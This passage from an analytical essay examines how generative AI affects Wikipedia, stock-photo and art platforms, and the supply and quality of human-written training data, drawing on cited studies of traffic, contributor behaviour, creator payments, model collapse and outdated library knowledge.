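*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius et al., 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that don't. Among newly created, popular articles, the ones similar to ChatGPT's output lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's release than the others did.

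The two studies don't contradict each other. Take an invented case in which articles that ChatGPT can match go from 100 views to 95, while the others go from 100 to 110. Total views rise from 200 to 205, as a study of whole editions would find. The comparison between articles gives:

(95 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −15

ChatGPT could therefore have replaced some visits while the encyclopedia as a whole was still growing. The effect may also be partly due to the articles themselves. Articles that a model can match are often straightforward and on familiar subjects, and interest in them may fade sooner after their creation than interest in unusual articles.

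Search summaries seem to have done more damage. Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different places, which allowed Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), to compare English articles with articles on the same subjects in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, whose readers did not yet have the summaries. Traffic to the English articles fell by about 15% relative to the others. The loss was largest for articles about culture and much smaller for science and technology, perhaps because a short summary is enough to answer a question such as who directed a film.

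An effect of that size could account for most of the overall fall. By Pew's count, the English edition has received 49% of all page views over the past decade. If it lost 15% and the other editions lost nothing, total views would drop by:

0.49 × 15% = 7%

The match with the Foundation's 8% is partly coincidence, because the periods differ and Google has also brought the summaries to other languages. But the timing is consistent with the summaries reducing Wikipedia's views, which held up through ChatGPT's first year and fell after Google put AI answers above its search results. The study of search clicks found that people who see a summary follow ordinary links about half as often as people who don't.

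Enterprise probably had little to do with this. Google has paid for it since 2022, and a live feed may well make its answers more up to date. But Google would almost certainly have summarised Wikipedia without paying, because the licence lets it reuse the text without a contract and its crawlers could read the pages anyway.

### Fewer new accounts

People registered about 317,000 new accounts a month on Wikimedia's projects in 2016 and 202,000 a month in 2025, a fall of 36%, by Henner's figures. The loss of readers explains only part of this. If readers had gone on registering at the 2016 rate, the fall in page views would have reduced the monthly number to:

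317,000 × 177 / 194 = 289,000

That accounts for 28,000 of the 115,000 missing registrations, about a quarter. The rest are missing because visitors have become less likely to open an account. Phones may be one reason. Their share of traffic rose from 62% in 2016 to 74% in 2025, and editing an article on a phone is much harder than reading one.

About 250,000 people edit at least one Wikipedia article in a given month, according to Briefly's *Six more AI outfits sign for Wikimedia's fastest APIs*. That number would soon pass a million if even half of new accounts stayed active for a year, so most people who register must edit little or not at all. A fall in registrations could mean that Wikipedia is losing future editors, or mostly people who would never have made an edit.

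Henner also reports that "edits per new user" have more than doubled, and concludes that a shrinking group of volunteers is doing more of the work. The statistic appears to be total edits divided by new registrations:

1.37 / 0.64 = 2.1

Henner may be right that experienced editors are under strain, but the ratio is not evidence of it, because it rises whenever registrations fall, even if the number of established editors has not dropped. Edits grew by 37% over the period, which could mean that established editors are working harder, that there are more of them, or that better tools let each person make more edits.

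Wikipedia, like Stack Overflow, had become unwelcoming to beginners long before they could turn to AI chatbots. In *The Decline of Wikipedia* (2013), Tom Simonite reported in MIT Technology Review that the number of active editors on the English edition fell from a peak of more than 51,000 in 2007 to 31,000 by the summer of 2013. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), blamed the tools and rules that editors had created to fight vandalism, which also led to the work of well-meaning newcomers being rejected. The number of active English editors later levelled off.

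The decline began in 2007, before the deals and ChatGPT, so neither can have caused it. AI may have made it worse later, and Henner says registrations have fallen faster since 2022. But the totals for 2016 and 2025 don't show how much of the fall came after ChatGPT, because a steady fall of 5% a year would produce the same two numbers.

### When the audience disappears

A natural experiment provides better evidence for the link between readers and the motivation of existing editors. In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere could still use the site, and the only change for them was the loss of many other users. Zhang and Zhu found in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011) that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. Those who seemed to care most about Wikipedia's social side cut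 back most.

This is a large effect, but the block was a much bigger shock than an 8% loss of page views. It removed fellow editors as well as readers, so some people may have stopped contributing because they missed the company or had fewer discussions to answer. People who read a Wikipedia article through a chatbot still learn from it, which can reassure editors who want the knowledge to spread, though those who watch an article's view count will see only the loss. Henner suggests showing editors how widely other services use their work, which might help if the AI companies supplied the numbers.

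Donations show no sign of falling yet. The Foundation's revenue reached a record in the year to June 2025, about $20 million more than the year before, according to Beutler Ink. Enterprise revenue grew by $4.9 million, so roughly three-quarters of the increase came from other sources. But these figures end just as the fall in page views was becoming visible, and fundraisers can make up for fewer visitors for a while by asking more often or more urgently.

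More urgent appeals for donations have their own risks. In December 2026, an appeal to British readers said that rising hardware costs were making Wikipedia more expensive to keep free. International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) reports that people on social media responded by pointing to the Foundation's finances. The reported $328 million in assets is about a year and a half of revenue. Some donors may also decide that the AI companies should pay instead, and give less as Enterprise grows, but there are no figures yet to test this.

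### Articles that nobody wrote

AI has given editors a new job as well as taking away some of their readers. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors on articles created in August 2024. They set each detector so that it would wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. It flagged more than 5% of the new English articles, and smaller shares of the German, French and Italian ones. If exactly 5% had been flagged and the detector had caught every machine-written article, the true share would have been:

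(0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 4%

The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and some promoted a business or one side of a controversy. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025), Huang, Xu and colleagues looked for changes in wording across existing articles and estimated the influence of language models at about 1% to 2% in certain categories. Both estimates are low compared with the one for the open web, but they are older, and detectors miss a lot of AI-written text.

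A language model can produce an article in a few seconds, but checking it can take an editor an afternoon. The text usually reads well, so the editor has to look up the references to see whether they exist and support it. Deleting an article normally requires about a week of public discussion. In August 2025, the English edition's editors let administrators use a shortcut called speedy deletion on pages that a language model has evidently written and no person has reviewed. The signs have to be fairly obvious, such as a sentence addressed to the person who typed the prompt, a reference to a nonexistent book, or a citation unrelated to the subject.

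This rule avoids the problem Reddit's moderators have with detectors, because an ordinary reader can check whether a cited book exists. But it catches only careless people. Someone who deletes the chatbot's greeting and adds two real references will get past it, even if the article is still wrong.

Editors have therefore made the general rule stricter. In late 2025 they issued guidance against using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 the English edition banned using them to generate or rewrite article text, except for basic corrections to an editor's own writing and translations that the editor checks. The Signpost (2025) reported in October that more people were being blocked over language models, and the community has since made persistent AI use a ground for a ban. Other language editions set their own rules.

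A ban on rewriting with AI is hard to enforce when the result is good. Volunteers have compiled a long public guide to the signs of AI writing, from stock phrases to oddly formatted links, and in January 2026 a developer released a plug-in that uses the guide to help a chatbot avoid them. The rule may mostly affect honest people, who now know what the community expects. It also settles arguments, because an editor who removes a suspicious paragraph now needs only a decent case that a machine wrote it, not proof that it is false.

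Volunteers would have this cleanup work even without Enterprise, because a person promoting a company can use a free chatbot to write the article whether or not the chatbot's developer pays the Foundation. But the deals make the labour look more one-sided, since volunteers are cleaning up after products that some of the Foundation's customers sell. Khattar and Kostakis's proposal to spend part of the revenue on contributors would make most sense for this work, for example by funding tools that check whether a reference exists.

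### The summaries that editors stopped

The Foundation has tried to use AI on Wikipedia itself, with mixed success. In June 2025 it proposed a two-week test of machine-written summaries at the top of articles, meant to make difficult articles easier to understand. A small share of mobile readers would be able to opt in. On the discussion page announcing the test, one editor replied only "Yuck". Others warned that the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability just as Google's summaries were giving people reasons to value that reliability. The Foundation paused the test within days, 404 Media reported.

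The editors had a strong practical objection, because they can correct a sentence in an article but would have had no normal way to discuss or source the wording of a summary they had not written. But a summary on Wikipedia would have kept readers one tap away from the full article, the references and the edit button. Many people are reading AI summaries of the same articles on Google, where editors have even less control over them.

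Wales has since agreed with the editors that people, not AI, should write the articles. In *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, Kitson (2026) reports that Wales considers invented facts a smaller problem in newer models but still a "very, very bad" one. He would let AI do duller jobs, such as finding a replacement for a dead link. He also imagines a search box that answers a question by quoting the relevant paragraph from an article, which would give readers an answer as quickly as a chatbot does, but in the editors' own words.

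## Art and photo platforms that pay contributors or let them opt out

Shutterstock, which sells stock pictures and videos, gives its contributors a share of what AI developers pay for their work. In 2024, Tumblr and WordPress.com planned to supply users' posts to AI companies unless the users opted out. DeviantArt, a site where artists show their work, launched an image generator in 2022 without announcing a data sale. It told artists to opt out of AI training one picture at a time, then made opting out the default when they protested.

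| | Shutterstock | Tumblr and WordPress.com | DeviantArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a contributor does nothing | Work can go into datasets | Public posts can go to partners | Work carries a "no AI" label |
| Payment to contributors | Share of licensing revenue | None announced | None |
| What opting out affects | Future datasets | Future sharing, plus a request to delete past copies | Developers who respect the label |
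| Opt-outs | About 1% of contributors by November 2023 | Unknown | Everyone, by default |

### How Shutterstock divides the money

Shutterstock began selling datasets for machine learning in July 2021, relying on a clause in its terms that lets it develop new products. OpenAI was an early customer. In an October 2022 Shutterstock press release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the data "critical to the training of DALL-E", the company's image generator. Shutterstock announced its Contributor Fund that month and first paid contributors for the OpenAI datasets before the end of the year. It added an opt-out in January 2023, eighteen months after it began selling the datasets.

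On its help page, in the version of October 2024, Shutterstock promises contributors an average of 20% of its data-licensing revenue. It divides the money according to how much of each person's content and metadata is in the datasets it sells. If that means counting pictures, each payment is roughly:

0.20 × revenue from the dataset × (contributor's pictures in it / all pictures in it)

In a hypothetical deal, a developer pays $1 million for 10 million pictures. Contributors receive 2 cents per picture, so someone with 500 pictures in the dataset gets $10. Real contributors can't easily check their payments, because their sales records don't list which pictures went into each dataset.

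The best evidence on typical payments comes from Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who asked 58 others what they had received. According to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023), the median was 0.69 cents for each picture in a portfolio, for half a year. The median portfolio held 2,112 pictures, so a photographer at both medians would have earned:

2,112 × $0.0069 = $14.57

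The highest rate was 3.78 cents per picture, which earned a photographer with 1,480 pictures about $56. The $4 million in the headline is much less certain, because Kneschke calculated it by multiplying the median rate from only 58 photographers by the 615 million pictures in Shutterstock's library.

Even so, these photographers received slightly more per picture in six months than Reddit earns from licensing an average comment in a year. They also sell pictures for a living or a side income, so a small payment has less unpaid goodwill to crowd out. But they don't get credit, since Shutterstock never tells the buyers who its contributors are. Stack Overflow, by contrast, promises its contributors credit but no money.

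Shutterstock (2023) reported that only about 1% of contributors had opted out of data deals, but this is weak evidence that the rest approved. Contributors who opt out give up future payments and can't recover anything Shutterstock has already sold, and a model trained without their work can still compete with them. Some contributors had probably forgotten their accounts. The figure also leaves out anyone who stayed opted in but uploaded less, as many of the Unsplash photographers did.

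Since June 2023, Shutterstock has accepted some pictures solely for data licensing, including ones it would reject for its ordinary marketplace, where customers buy pictures individually. At Kneschke's median rate, another 100 pictures would earn a photographer $1.38 a year. Few people would take new pictures for that amount, but uploading leftovers from a paid job takes little effort.

### A setting for every blog

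In February 2024, 404 Media's *Tumblr and WordPress to Sell Users' Data to Train AI Tools* reported that Automattic, which owns both platforms, was about to make deals with OpenAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. Automattic responded with *Protecting User Choice* (2024), a statement confirming that it was working with "select AI companies". It said it would share public posts from sites hosted on Tumblr and WordPress.com, but not from sites hosted elsewhere that used its plug-ins. It also said its partners' plans had to fit what its community cared about: "attribution, opt-outs, and control". The statement did not mention paying bloggers.

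Tumblr users who objected had to turn on "Prevent third-party sharing" separately for each blog, and Dazed noted that they could do so only in a web browser, not in the app. This takes little effort for someone who posts every day, but someone who stopped blogging years ago and forgot the password is unlikely to hear about the setting, and a blogger who has died can't change it. On platforms with so many old posts, the default therefore determines what happens to a large amount of writing.

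Automattic also promised to tell partners regularly about people who opted out later, and to ask partners to remove those people's posts from existing data and future training. Its head of AI, Andrew Spittle, said conversations with partners led him to believe they would honour the requests. This assurance is weaker than Stack Overflow's, which says it requires former partners to retrain their models.

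WP Tavern, a site that covers WordPress, pointed out that AI companies could already crawl these public posts, and that the deals only made access easier. A contract could help bloggers, because Automattic can pass on their wishes to a partner, while an unknown scraper may ignore them. But Automattic was blocking the major AI crawlers by default, and Tumblr said it would keep discouraging them "save for those with which we partner". If a blogger never changed the settings, a deal would give partners access to posts that Automattic was otherwise trying to keep from AI crawlers.

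404 Media also reported that AI companies could buy access to a million WordPress posts a day through a live feed called the firehose. Automattic did not answer the outlet's questions about whether it had already sent users' data. There seems to be no public count of how many people opted out, and no study of whether they posted less afterwards.

YouTube, by contrast, lets outside companies train on a creator's videos only if the creator turns on a setting and chooses which companies to allow (*Your content & third-party training*). This leaves the platform with fewer videos to offer AI developers, but it knows that the creators in the programme agreed to join.

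### DeviantArt reverses its default

DeviantArt launched its AI image generator, DreamUp, in November 2022. It used Stable Diffusion, a model trained on pictures collected from across the web, including many from DeviantArt. At first, artists had to opt out of AI training one picture at a time, and many had uploaded thousands. Artnet News' *DeviantArt’s New A.I. Generator Angers Artists for Promising—But Failing—to Protect Creator’s Rights* reported that the company gave in after less than 12 hours and labelled every work on the site as not authorised for AI datasets.

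DeviantArt adds the label "noai" or "noimageai", an instruction to AI developers, to a picture's page and sends it with downloaded files. DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* says the company's terms require outside developers to leave labelled pictures out of their training data. A developer who ignores the terms can still copy the pictures, and the label can't remove anything that Stable Diffusion has already learned. Many artists called the change "meaningless", according to Dazed.

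DeviantArt also says that it has never used members' work to train DreamUp and never will. Many artists believed that it had or was about to, and they later acted on that belief. DreamUp could already imitate their styles, which probably made the denial less reassuring.

### Fewer works on DeviantArt, but not on Instagram

In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) followed 4,947 artists who had appeared in DeviantArt's daily selection of featured work and did not use AI. Of these, 4,388 made digital art, which image generators can imitate easily. The other 559 made crafts such as jewellery and dolls and served as the comparison group. Relative to this group, the number of works digital artists published each month fell 21% after DreamUp arrived. Peukert and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 22%.

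The size of the estimated fall depends on the method. The 21% figure comes from a Poisson regression, which suits counts that are often zero. An ordinary linear regression gives a fall of 12%, with a margin of error that includes zero. Capping the output counted for the most productive artists lowers the Poisson estimate to 14%, so a few prolific artists strongly influence it. Craft artists also posted slightly more after the launch, so part of the estimated fall reflects their increase rather than a drop among digital artists.

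Lin could collect data only from accounts that still existed about ten months after the launch. Some artists had closed their accounts in protest, and nobody has counted them. If digital artists were more likely than others to do so, as Lin thinks probable, the true loss was larger. Among the artists still in the data, digital artists were no more likely than others to stop publishing altogether.

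By November 2022 the public could also use DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which threatened digital artists more than craft artists such as jewellers. Lin therefore looked at 1,467 artists who were also on Instagram. The digital artists in this group cut their DeviantArt posts by about 24% relative to the craft artists, but their Instagram posts by only 6%, which could easily be chance. They apparently kept making art but withheld some of it from DeviantArt. However, the margin of error for the Instagram estimate runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so general discouragement about image generators may explain part of the decline on DeviantArt.

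The artists did not hold back their best work more than their other work. Pictures they posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram got more likes on Instagram than pictures they posted only on Instagram, and this gap stayed about the same after the launch. More successful artists did not cut back more than others, whereas more successful photographers on Unsplash did. Companies look for illustrators on DeviantArt, and students build portfolios there, so artists had a reason to keep showing good work even if they posted less.

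Artists who used AI, about 11% of Lin's sample, published 55% to 60% more after the launch. New arrivals who used it published far more than these artists, and those who joined in August 2023 averaged about 1,500 works a month.

### A tool that lasted two days

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) compares the results of opposite decisions about AI that two Chinese art platforms made in early 2023. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated artwork on February 22. On March 6, Lofter introduced a tool that generated profile pictures from written descriptions. Lofter said the same day that it had not trained the tool on users' work, and it took the tool offline two days later.

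Activity on Lofter fell by more than 15% and stayed lower for at least six months, according to Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), which summarises a talk by Fu. On Graffiti Kingdom, activity rose by around 2% for about two months, even though a ban had removed AI-generated uploads from the platform. The analysis uses the logarithm of uploads plus one, and most creators upload nothing in most months, so neither figure directly measures the change in the number of pictures uploaded.

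The study compares people who had been members for the same length of time. For example, it compares someone in their tenth month when Lofter launched the tool with earlier members in their own tenth month. This accounts for enthusiasm fading the longer people use a site, but not for AI news that reached every artist in March 2023. The result from Graffiti Kingdom helps rule out general anxiety about AI as the cause of the fall on Lofter, because that anxiety should have reduced activity on Graffiti Kingdom too.

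Only 7% of thousands of complaints about AI concerned how well the tool worked. The rest were about being replaced, the poor quality of AI art, or copyright. Huang and colleagues conclude that creators were responding to what they thought the decision meant for their future on the platform. Popular creators cut back more than others, as did people who were active on several platforms and could easily post elsewhere.

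Both studies measure reactions to an image generator, not to a data licensing deal. A generator on the same site competes with the artists for attention and perhaps for customers. Quietly selling a dataset to an outside company might provoke a milder response. DeviantArt's artists were also angry about training, so Lin's estimate combines the effects of both grievances. On Lofter, fear of replacement was enough to cause a fall even though the company denied using members' pictures.

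Many artists continued to post less even though Lofter removed its tool within days and DeviantArt changed its default almost immediately. This makes the results more worrying for platforms, because an opt-out introduced after a controversy may come too late to change artists' minds.

### How payment can cost creators their customers

Policymakers usually propose two remedies: paying creators and giving them the right to opt out. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining them could raise creators' incomes while taking away their customers.

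Their model describes a platform similar to Shutterstock. It sells pictures by two creators, H and L, and pictures generated by an AI that it has trained on both creators' work. H's pictures have quality *q_H* and L's have a lower quality, *q_L*. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line between the two creators' styles. A creator's picture is worth less to a buyer the further it is from that buyer's taste, but an AI picture fits every buyer's taste exactly.

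The platform sets a price *P* for the creators' pictures and a separate price *P_AI* for AI pictures. Creators receive a share *α* of the revenue from their own sales. Staying on the platform costs each of them *φ* times the quality of their work, and a creator who leaves takes the training data away. If the platform pays nothing for that data, L stays only if:

α · D_L · P ≥ φ · q_L

Here *D_L* is the share of buyers who choose L's pictures. Now suppose the platform must also share AI revenue with creators who agree to training, at the same rate *α* and split equally. L can then stay without selling a single picture, as long as:

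α · ½ · D_AI · P_AI ≥ φ · q_L

With α = 0.5, φ = 0.04 and q_L = 0.4, staying costs L 0.016. Without payment for data, L's pictures must therefore bring in 0.032 in sales. With payment, AI sales of 0.064 are enough. This threshold is higher because L gets only a quarter of the AI revenue, but AI pictures sell to far more people. The table comes from putting these values and q_H = 0.7 into Luo and colleagues' formulas, for an AI model that has no useful quality until the platform trains it on the creators' pictures.

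| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Buyers who choose L | 11% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose H | 41% | 7.5% |
| Buyers who choose AI | 48% | 92.5% |
| L's income after costs | 0 | 0.11 |
| H's income after costs | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Platform's profit | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Buyers' gain | 0.09 | 0.003 |
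| Total | 0.46 | 0.51 |

When the platform doesn't pay for data, it keeps all of the 0.55 from an AI picture but only half of the 0.29 from a creator's picture. It would prefer to sell more AI pictures, but then L would leave, the AI would become much worse, and the platform's profit would drop from 0.34 to at most 0.06. So the platform keeps creators' pictures cheap enough for L to make exactly the 0.032 in sales that L needs to stay.

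Once the platform shares AI revenue, L receives about 0.13 from it, eight times the cost of staying. The platform no longer has to protect L's sales and raises the price of creators' pictures to 0.63. No buyer values L's pictures that highly, so L sells nothing. Buyers switch to the AI because the platform has made creators' pictures more expensive, not because the AI has become better or cheaper.

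Both creators are better off, and the total gain rises because AI pictures suit people's tastes more closely. Buyers lose almost all their earlier gain because the platform charges the most they are willing to pay for an AI picture. The platform also loses in this example and would not pay unless a law required it. With other numbers, it would choose to pay, since keeping L by selling pictures cheaply can cost more than sharing the AI revenue.

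The difference grows as the AI improves. A platform that doesn't pay creators for their data raises only the price of the AI and leaves their sales alone, while one that pays them also raises the price of their pictures. In the example, H loses its last customers once the AI's quality before training on the creators' work reaches 0.15. By then both creators earn money only by supplying data, and they earn more as the AI improves.

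Some changes to the model weaken the result. If people find it hard to get what they want from the AI, the platform may do better by letting L sell pictures again. Splitting the money by how much each person's data improves the AI can leave a weak creator with too little to stay. Shutterstock's formula does neither, because it rewards the volume of content regardless of quality.

### Why the result may not carry over

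The model has only two creators, and the platform loses most of its profit if either one leaves. Shutterstock has hundreds of millions of pictures and would lose little if one photographer left. It already has little reason to keep prices low for any one contributor, so paying for data wouldn't remove much protection. The threat would be more serious if a large group of photographers could agree to leave together.

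The payments in the model are also generous. L earns more from data than L lost in sales, while Kneschke's median photographer received about $29 a year. That is a welcome extra for existing pictures, which cost almost nothing to leave on the site, but it wouldn't pay for many new ones. Luo and colleagues leave open whether payment would keep people producing new work as AI improves.

Unpaid forums differ even more from the model. People who answer questions on Stack Overflow have no sales, so the first condition would require all of them to leave. They stay for reasons the model doesn't include. Reddit and Stack Overflow can also keep old posts when their authors leave, which removes much of the pressure that protects L. Reddit doesn't set the price of Google's AI answers, so it can't move readers between people and AI as the model's platform does.

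A looser version of the argument might still apply if readers and thanks take the place of sales. A forum that relies on volunteers has to keep enough readers on its own pages for writing to feel worthwhile. If it could pay those volunteers well for training data, it could let an AI answer the readers instead. But Reddit's licensing income is far too small for that. Even if its users received all of it, they would get less than a cent per comment, and few would give up their audience for that.

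## What the changes mean for the quality and values of training corpora

A developer who trains a language model in 2027 can still use most of what volunteers wrote before ChatGPT, because the platforms keep old posts when contributors leave. The developer won't have the text those people would have written since then, much of it about software, products and events that didn't exist in 2022. How much this hurts later models depends on whether developers can get the same information elsewhere.

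### What a private chat leaves out

Suppose a new version of a programming library breaks a common function. Someone posts the error message and version number on a forum, and the first reply suggests a workaround. Two days later, someone comments that it fails on large files. Another user posts a better workaround, which eventually gets more votes, and six months later somebody adds that the latest release has fixed the bug. A model trained on this page gets two solutions, some evidence about which is better, and dates that show when each applied.

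In a chat, the same programmer pastes in the error, tries the model's suggestion and perhaps comes back to complain. The log may include failed attempts that nobody would bother to post on a forum, which makes it more informative than a forum thread in some ways. But only one person has judged the answer. If they stop replying, the model's developer can't easily tell whether the code worked or the programmer gave up, and nobody with more experience will come across a mistake and correct it.

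The company that runs the chatbot also owns the log of its conversations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could strengthen whichever company attracts users first, because it can learn from their conversations while the public text its competitors need stops growing. The early decline in posts probably did models little harm, though, because it tended to be largest for programming languages with plenty of public code.

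### Why rare subjects disappear first

Some of the text used to train new models was written by earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of repeating this over several generations, which they call model collapse. A model first loses rare material, and in the late stage its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

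Bad luck in sampling is enough to start the process, even if every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose that 1 forum post in 100 is about a rare disease. The first model learns that proportion exactly and writes 100 new posts, and the second model learns from those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or 37%. The same calculation for other subjects gives:

| Share of posts on the subject | Chance that 100 new posts contain none |
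|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Once a subject disappears, no later model in the chain can bring it back. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round, and after two rounds there is about a 53% chance that the disease is gone. Shumailov and colleagues show that a subject with share *q* eventually disappears with probability 1 − *q*, which here is 99%. Real training sets are far larger than 100 posts, so a subject with a 1% share is safe for a very long time, but one that appears in only a handful of documents could be lost much sooner.

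Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent the data exactly and training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement for the whole dataset. They then trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

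When contributors leave, they can make rare material scarcer before any model does. This happened at Unsplash, where the variety of new pictures fell as photographers left.

### Keeping the human text

Developers normally keep their old data when they collect more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two chains of models. In one, each new synthetic dataset replaces the previous dataset, and in the other, it is added to the original data and the earlier synthetic data.

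Their mathematical argument uses linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times the first model's. If the datasets accumulate, generation *i* adds at most about 1/*i*² as much, because all the earlier data dilute its mistakes:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < 1.65

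After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's if each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, and at most 1.64 times if it is added to the earlier data. If each purely synthetic dataset is larger than the last, the error grows slowly but without limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models of up to 125 million parameters trained to write stories for young children. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about human text. When the researchers used pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it, and later models no longer produced details such as glasses.

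A limit on the error doesn't guarantee that models will keep improving. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the same result as a minimum error that more data can't reduce. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes a related point about accumulation, which is that a model can avoid the runaway decline and still end up worse than one trained only on real data.

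The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. They argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all the earlier data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the paper is not an independent assessment, though its point about deleted data is hard to dispute.

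In experiments closer to ordinary practice, synthetic text looks useful in moderation. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third model-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style material, which a model had written from keywords or outlines, did worse than those trained on web text. The researchers tested only one generation of training on synthetic text, so their results don't show what happens after several.

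In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities went further and trained small models entirely on synthetic text. They started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and turned them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and exercises. Their 600-million-parameter model trained on far less text than Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, and scored 4.7 points below it on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones. It did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

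Wikipedia's volunteers maintain a list of important subjects, and most of the articles came from it. The method needs very little human text, but that text is unusually good because people have spent years choosing and correcting it. An encyclopedia that lost its editors would be a poorer starting point, no matter how many exercises a model could make from it.

Research on model collapse also mostly assumes that facts don't change. An AI developer who keeps every human post from before 2023 can avoid the worst of model collapse, but those posts won't cover a software library released in 2026.

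### Why coding models improved anyway

Coding models went from suggesting short functions to completing large software tasks with little help during the same period that people almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow. The models therefore probably did not need a steady supply of new forum questions to improve.

AI developers had other sources of data. Public code repositories contain finished programs and the history of every change, and many include discussions where maintainers argue about a bug or reject a proposed fix. These discussions preserve much of what makes a forum thread valuable, including dates and disagreement. Official documentation explains new features, usually on the day they come out. AI companies also pay programmers to write and grade solutions, and can train models on some of their users' chats.

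Problems with checkable answers may have helped most, because they don't require anyone to write a solution. A model attempts a programming task several times, a computer runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a version of this method for its R1 model in January 2025. The model can find solutions that no forum user posted, and the tests filter out many of the errors that would otherwise build up from one generation of models to the next.

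The method works less well where nobody can write a reliable test. A computer can check whether a program sorts a list, but not whether a tent leaks after two years or a landlord is bluffing about an eviction. People on Reddit describe these things from experience. Progress in coding is therefore good evidence that forums can be replaced as a source of programming skill, but much weaker evidence that the rest of their content can be replaced.

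### Tests on newer software

A model can get better at programming and still have outdated knowledge of the tools it uses. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that maintainers had added, removed or altered.

The models did about equally well on the unchanged functions in every version of the library. On the others, they generally did worse in newer versions. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on these than on the unchanged functions. Telling a model which version to write for made no measurable difference, but giving it the relevant documentation added 10 to 20 points. Some of the wrong answers would have been correct for another version.

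One would expect this if people had stopped discussing new releases in public. But it could also have happened with the forums still fully active, because fewer people have had time to use a recent release and publish their code. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which accuracy also fell for recent versions with little coverage in the training data. Neither comparison separates the effect of missing forum posts from that of missing code. Doing so would require training two otherwise identical models, one with recent posts and one without.

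Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools, whereas coding agents can look things up. They argue that agents look things up only when they notice a gap in their knowledge. If an old function still runs, the agent gets no error message and has no reason to open the documentation.

Older models also struggled when they were given the information they needed. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes that library maintainers had made after December 2023. When the models were given a short description of the change, 42.55% of the resulting code ran, compared with 66.36% when they were given full documentation. The researchers counted only code that at least tried to follow the change, so the 42.55% figure overstates how well the models did with a short description, when about a quarter of the code ignored the change. Asking a model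 to check its own work raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points. The models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which were well behind the best ones by 2026.

Documentation therefore makes up for part of what a model hasn't learned. But it usually describes how a function should behave, and the thread in the invented example existed because the function didn't behave that way.

### How community votes shaped models

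Forum votes indicate what a community approves of as well as which code works, and AI developers have used them to measure both. In 2019, years before Reddit began licensing its data, OpenAI used Reddit votes to select training data for GPT-2. It collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept only those whose links had a score of at least three.

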